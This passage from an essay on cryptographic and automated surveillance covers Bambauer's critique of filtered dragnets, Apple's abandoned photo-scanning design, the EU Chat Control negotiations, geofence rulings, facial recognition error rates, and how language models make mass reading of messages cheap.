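Garfinkel acknowledged that privacy-preserving surveillance would help enforce unjust laws just as well as just ones, but he spent only a few sentences on it. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), by the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, centres on a similar worry. A filtered dragnet is an automated search of many people's data that starts from the details of a crime. The police learn nothing about a person unless that person very probably committed the crime, and then they learn only the relevant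 facts. The encrypted search for the bank robbers nearly meets this definition. Most current uses of DNA matching and facial recognition don't, but Bambauer expects that they eventually will.

She does not oppose such searches, and in an earlier post, *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*, she defended orders that make companies search for phones that were near a crime. She agrees with Garfinkel that technology can improve privacy and security together, and uses a Virginia robbery as an example. Police obtained location records, without names, for 19 phones near the scene. An hour of data ruled out 16 of the 18 innocent people, and another hour ruled out the other two, without police identifying or questioning any of them. Before that, investigators had pursued a woman's ex-boyfriend because of a false tip, and another person because they owned the same kind of car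 as the robber.

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Chatrie v. United States*, in June 2026. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The ruling is based on privacy, and Bambauer thinks privacy will be a poor guide once searches reveal almost nothing except crimes.

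Bambauer objects that American criminal justice depends on low detection rates. Legislatures have outlawed a great many things, sentences are harsh, and police and prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to pursue. People tolerate this partly because the authorities miss most offences. She estimates that even a violent crime has less than a 20% chance of leading to a prosecution.

Legislatures have used long sentences to make up for low detection. If one thief in 20 goes to prison for five years, the average punishment is three months per theft. If the police start catching 19 in 20 and the sentence stays the same, the average rises to four years and nine months. Applying every law to everyone would then create what Bambauer calls a country of convicts. Officials could instead let most offenders off, but that would leave everyone else "at the mercy of the constable's pity".

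Officials could abuse that power without learning anything irrelevant about anyone. They could search for some crimes and not others, search only certain groups' data, or ignore matches that implicated their friends. Bambauer gives examples meant to worry both sides of American politics. A state that banned abortion could use location data to find people who had sought an abortion. Another could combine location and credit card records to find people without a gun licence who had crossed a state line to shop at a gun show.

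She also cites surveys in which people rated a dog sniffing for drugs as more invasive than a dog sniffing for bombs, although the experience is the same until the dog alerts. This difference suggests that some objections to surveillance are objections to the law it enforces. It also shows how much Garfinkel's choice of a bomb-sniffing dog helped his argument, since almost nobody defends a right to carry bombs in public.

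Garfinkel's distinction between necessity and abuse does not cover abuse that comes from the laws themselves or from officials' choices about whom to punish. In these cases the police do need to know who broke the law, so there is no surplus information for cryptography to remove.

Detection is nowhere near perfect. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a book on digital policing, describes the case of Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia over purse thefts in Louisiana. Facial recognition had misidentified Reid, who had never been to Louisiana. But officials don't need perfect detection to have evidence that most people have broken some law. If someone commits 20 minor offences a year and the authorities have an independent 10% chance of detecting each one, the chance that they detect at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

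### The proposed remedy

Bambauer wants American courts to accept filtered dragnets in exchange for limits on what the state can do with them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under her interpretation, an arrest or prison sentence would be reasonable only if the conduct was bad enough to deserve it. She thinks that with much better detection, sentences for many crimes could fall to weeks or days without causing more crime. A search would be reasonable only if police used the technology evenhandedly, by investigating similar crimes in similar ways and searching the widest available pool of people. They couldn't, for example, limit a DNA search to people they had arrested before.

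The changes would have to happen at the same time. Shorter sentences without better detection might increase crime, and better detection under existing laws would expose many more people to harsh punishment. Bambauer doubts that legislatures could make both changes together, so she turns to the Supreme Court.

I find this the least convincing part of her argument. The Court has upheld the arrest of a mother for a seatbelt offence and rejected a driver's complaint that police would not have stopped a white person for the same traffic violation. Bambauer herself calls the agenda ambitious, "almost embarrassingly so". It would also do nothing for the people who most need the protection, those in countries whose courts can't restrain the government.

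Tokson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, has a similar fear but recommends different safeguards. He argues that AI policing weakens checks on the executive and concentrates power in fewer hands. He wants courts to consider whether a human is involved in enforcement encounters and whether civilians have meaningful oversight. Bambauer, by contrast, sees an advantage in reducing officers' control over whom they investigate, because a computer match to a wealthy suspect is harder to ignore than an informant's tip. Both have a point, since an officer with discretion can protect a friend but can also refuse an unjust order. An automated system would need the cooperation of far fewer people than the Stasi did.

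### What public rules and divided keys can do

Cryptography could help make enforcement more evenhanded. An agency can use the commitments and proofs described in the previous section to show that it applied the same rule to every record. It could also publish a commitment to each match and later report whether the match led to charges. Outsiders could then see how often officials let people off, and a court could examine individual cases for favouritism. But this record would not include crimes that the police never searched for. To find those, an auditor would have to compare the searches with a separate list of reported crimes.

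Dividing the keys among several agencies makes secret searches harder, but it also lets each agency protect its friends. An agency usually won't know whom a search will expose, but an official who already knows who committed the crime could refuse to take part.

Neither safeguard narrows the laws or shortens the sentences. In *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology*, published by Tech Policy Press, another legal scholar, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, warns about the abuse of data-driven policing. According to Bambauer, Ferguson would allow dragnets that a legislature had explicitly authorised. This would give the public more say over the technology, but legislatures also wrote the overbroad laws that worry Bambauer.

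The best protection would be a public rule restricting the system to a short list of grave crimes. Garfinkel's original concern was mass murder, and Bambauer's objection has little force against a system that looks only for people planning it, because few people do this and hardly anyone thinks it should be legal.

The danger is that the list of permitted uses would grow. American law limits wiretaps to listed offences, but there are many of these, including gambling and drug dealing. Bambauer describes the outrage when governments adopt surveillance to catch terrorists or smugglers and then use it to enforce drug laws. If every keyholder had to approve a new use, one independent agency with a key could block it, but a legislature could order that agency to comply or replace it. Cryptographers call a party honest if it follows the protocol, so a keyholder can be honest in this sense while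 helping to enforce an unjust law.

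## How the talk's claims compare with surveillance in practice

Apple came closest to building the kind of surveillance Garfinkel described. In 2021 it designed a search of its customers' photos that used cryptography similar to that in the bank-robber protocol, but later abandoned the plan.

### Apple's search for known images

Apple wanted to find child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo store, without looking at anyone's other pictures. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review describe the design:

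1. Child safety organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. A hash here is a number computed from a picture, and Apple's version, NeuralHash, stays the same if someone crops the picture slightly or turns it black and white. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have submitted, and puts an encrypted list of them on every phone.
2. When a phone uploads a photo, it compares the photo's hash with the list using private set intersection, a set intersection search in which neither side sees the other's entries. The phone can't tell whether the photo matched. It sends Apple an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the photo.
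3. Apple can open the vouchers for matching photos only if the account has passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. It can never open the others.
4. An Apple employee looks at the small copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it.

The threshold works by splitting a secret key into shares. If the key is 7 and the threshold is two, the shares can be points on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Someone with only the point (1, 10) knows nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Someone who also has (2, 13) can draw the line and read off the 7. A threshold of 30 works the same way with a more complicated curve, and each matching photo in effect gives Apple one more point on it.

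Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. It cautiously assumed a false-match rate of one in a million photos and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches would be less than one in 10^32. Even at a one-in-a-trillion chance per account per year, a billion accounts would produce an average of one false flag every thousand years.

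Errors aren't fully independent, since 30 nearly identical holiday photos might all match the same listed image. People can also cause errors on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple's human reviewers were meant to catch such cases. Still, the system is far more accurate than the bomb-sniffing dog with its 10,000 false barks, because it looks for copies of pictures that somebody has already found and listed. There is no such list for a plot to release a new pathogen, so a search for plotters would need software that judges unfamiliar material, which makes many more mistakes.

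### Why Apple withdrew

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) opposed the whole approach, which they called client-side scanning because the search happens on the user's own device. They argued that it amounts to bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed". They worried most that the list would grow. A government could demand that pictures it merely disliked be added, and a software update could extend the search from photos to text. They also thought that criminals could evade the scan and that hackers or abusive partners could exploit it.

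Apple had anticipated part of this. Every phone in the world would get the same list, and users could check that theirs matched a published fingerprint. An auditor could confirm that each entry came from organisations under two governments. These safeguards protect against secret additions to the list, but much less against open ones, because a legislature could order Apple to change the rules. Abelson and colleagues concluded that only policy decisions prevented a wider search, and nothing in Apple's design gives reason to doubt that.

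Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. In 2023 its head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, defended the decision in a reply to a child safety group, saying that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance, which was essentially the critics' argument. So Garfinkel was right that someone can search data without being able to read it, but the public had little reason to trust that the search would stay narrow.

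### The European Union's unfinished law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, widely known as Chat Control, that included scanning encrypted messages for child abuse. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version in November 2025, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The remaining dispute is mostly about voluntary scanning, in which a company chooses to search its own service, as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently do.

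The temporary EU rules that allowed voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse lapsed on 3 April 2026. The EPP Group, the largest party group in the European Parliament, said that as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse went missing every day as a result. The figure comes from a campaigning party and counts reports, not confirmed crimes. In July the EU restored the rules until 3 April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* describes.

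The permanent law was still unsettled in early December 2026. Parliament wants searches to cover only known images and particular suspects, with a judge's approval. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the governments were considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for new images and grooming (adults befriending children to abuse them) as well, according to a leaked German cable summarised in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). Spain's representative pointed out that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

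Negotiators had provisionally agreed in June to leave encrypted messages out. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on people's phones before encryption. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

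Better cryptography would settle little of this. Parliament and the governments disagree about whom companies may search, for what, and on whose authority. A system like Apple's leaves all three questions open. Grooming is also much harder to detect than known images, because software has to judge the meaning of a conversation.

### Bystanders' phone records

American police have not adopted the private search that Segal and colleagues designed for cell-tower dumps. Judges have begun to question whether police may obtain the dumps at all. In February 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi refused four applications for dumps, reasoning that the government was asking to search everyone near the towers without reason to suspect them. Two months later a federal judge in Nevada reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Spurlock*, where one dump had covered 1,686 phones. The judge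 still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith.

Geofence warrants raise the same problem. They require a company to identify the devices near a place at a certain time, so police start with a location instead of a suspect. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that such warrants were unconstitutional however carefully police drafted them. The Supreme Court ruled more narrowly in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Virginia robbery case. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the justices voted six to three to treat obtaining even two hours of location records as a search.

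The government had relied on an older doctrine that people give up their privacy in information they share with a company. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the idea that phone users give up this privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The lower courts still have to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and whether police had shown probable cause, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

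None of these rulings required cryptographic filtering, and no American police agency is known to use it for such searches. *Chatrie* might make it more attractive. If police received only the phone numbers that appeared near several robberies, they could argue that they never obtained the bystanders' records, and a judge might find the request easier to approve. But the computers would still process everybody's records, and the Court hasn't said whether that alone would count as a search.

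Google has meanwhile protected far more bystanders by a simpler method, storing location histories on users' own devices. According to the privacy site I Am Not the Product, it began the move in 2023 and stopped answering geofence warrants in 2025, while Microsoft, Uber and others still store such data themselves. Feigenbaum and Ford considered a similar possibility for phone networks. Keeping the records out of reach protects people from speculative police searches but may also let the next robber go free, and Garfinkel wanted to avoid having to choose between privacy and catching criminals.

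### Error rates and facial recognition

Garfinkel thought facial recognition had an advantage over a police officer's hunches because the public could know how often the technology was wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, publishes such figures. In its tests on good portrait photos, the best programs have a miss rate close to one in a thousand when they search 12 million people for someone who is among them.

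A search is more dangerous when the person isn't in the database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers' faces once in a million comparisons. A search of 12 million photos will turn up about 12 innocent people. Police can set a higher threshold for similarity, which removes most false matches but also misses more real ones. Many departments instead ask for a list of the closest faces, and a program set up this way always returns someone. The picture police submit is often a blurred frame from a shop camera, taken from above, unlike the portraits in the test.

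Average figures can also hide large differences between groups. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

A recent case in Britain shows what happens when police learn their software's error rates. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated the program that searches the Police National Database, and the government published the results in December 2025. At one setting, a search for a person who wasn't in the database produced a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

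Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to documents reported by the Guardian. They raised the threshold to reduce it, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and police leaders reversed the change a month later. The government has since bought a different program. Garfinkel was right that software makes such a measurement possible, but the informed public discussion he hoped for began more than a year after police leaders reversed the change.

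Face recognition can also produce very few false alerts in practice. London's Metropolitan Police scanned over three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts, or about three per million faces. The cameras compared passers-by with a limited list of wanted people, and officers could check an alert on the spot. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, although ten cases are too few to say much about the size of any bias. The police can't say how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

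A false match does the most harm when officers treat it as proof. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after software matched a shop video to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who hadn't seen the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. That choice wasn't independent evidence, because the software had searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the pictures was likely to see a resemblance.

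The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified this way without other evidence connecting them to the crime. More cases have come out since, including that of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, although bank records placed her over a thousand miles away. The total number of such arrests is unknown, partly because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

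In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The rule would have prevented his arrest even if the software were no more accurate. The program's error rate doesn't measure how often the police will check its answer, and the error rate of the whole process is what matters to the person arrested.

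### Language models as readers

Garfinkel hoped that software would process people's data so that officials would not have to read it themselves. In 2018 no program could read ordinary messages well enough to replace an analyst. Language models now can, and they do it cheaply. If an average person sends and receives 1,500 words a day and a small model processes a million words for 15 cents, reading one person's messages for a year would cost about eight cents, and reading those of 330 million people would cost about $27 million. A human reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could keep up with the messages of 80 people, so the same job would take about four million readers.

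This possibility was central to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of every person's whole life. Amodei thought the law had not yet adapted to this ability, and said that Anthropic supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

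The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military may use what it buys. The point about suppliers has some merit, because elected governments answer to voters and courts, and a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for legislation. But both sides could be sincere and still disagree about real programmes, because buying data from brokers and analysing it in bulk may be both lawful and what most people would call mass surveillance. *Chatrie* didn't settle whether this is lawful, since the police in that case had demanded the records with a warrant rather than buying them.

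When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. After criticism, OpenAI amended its own agreement with the department to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. During those months, contracts between the government and its suppliers therefore set some of the limits that a surveillance law could have set.

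Two known government uses of AI show how differently automation can affect privacy. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used language models to translate and summarise tips from the public, according to the government's inventory of its AI systems. Staff would have had to read those tips anyway, so the software may reduce what they see. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which Axios reported in March 2025, used AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support of Hamas. This software made it practical to check the political opinions of people whom officials would probably never have looked at.

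Automated screening can even increase the number of people whose files humans read. Analysts who check 10,000 people by hand intrude on 10,000 people. If a model instead checks 100 million people and flags one in a thousand, the analysts have 100,000 files to open. They look at a smaller share of the people checked, but at ten times as many people.

A language model is also less selective than a bomb-sniffing dog, because an official can ask it about a person's health, politics or love life by typing a different question. The NSA employees who looked up their former partners had to read the records themselves, but with a model that had access to those records, they could have asked for a summary.
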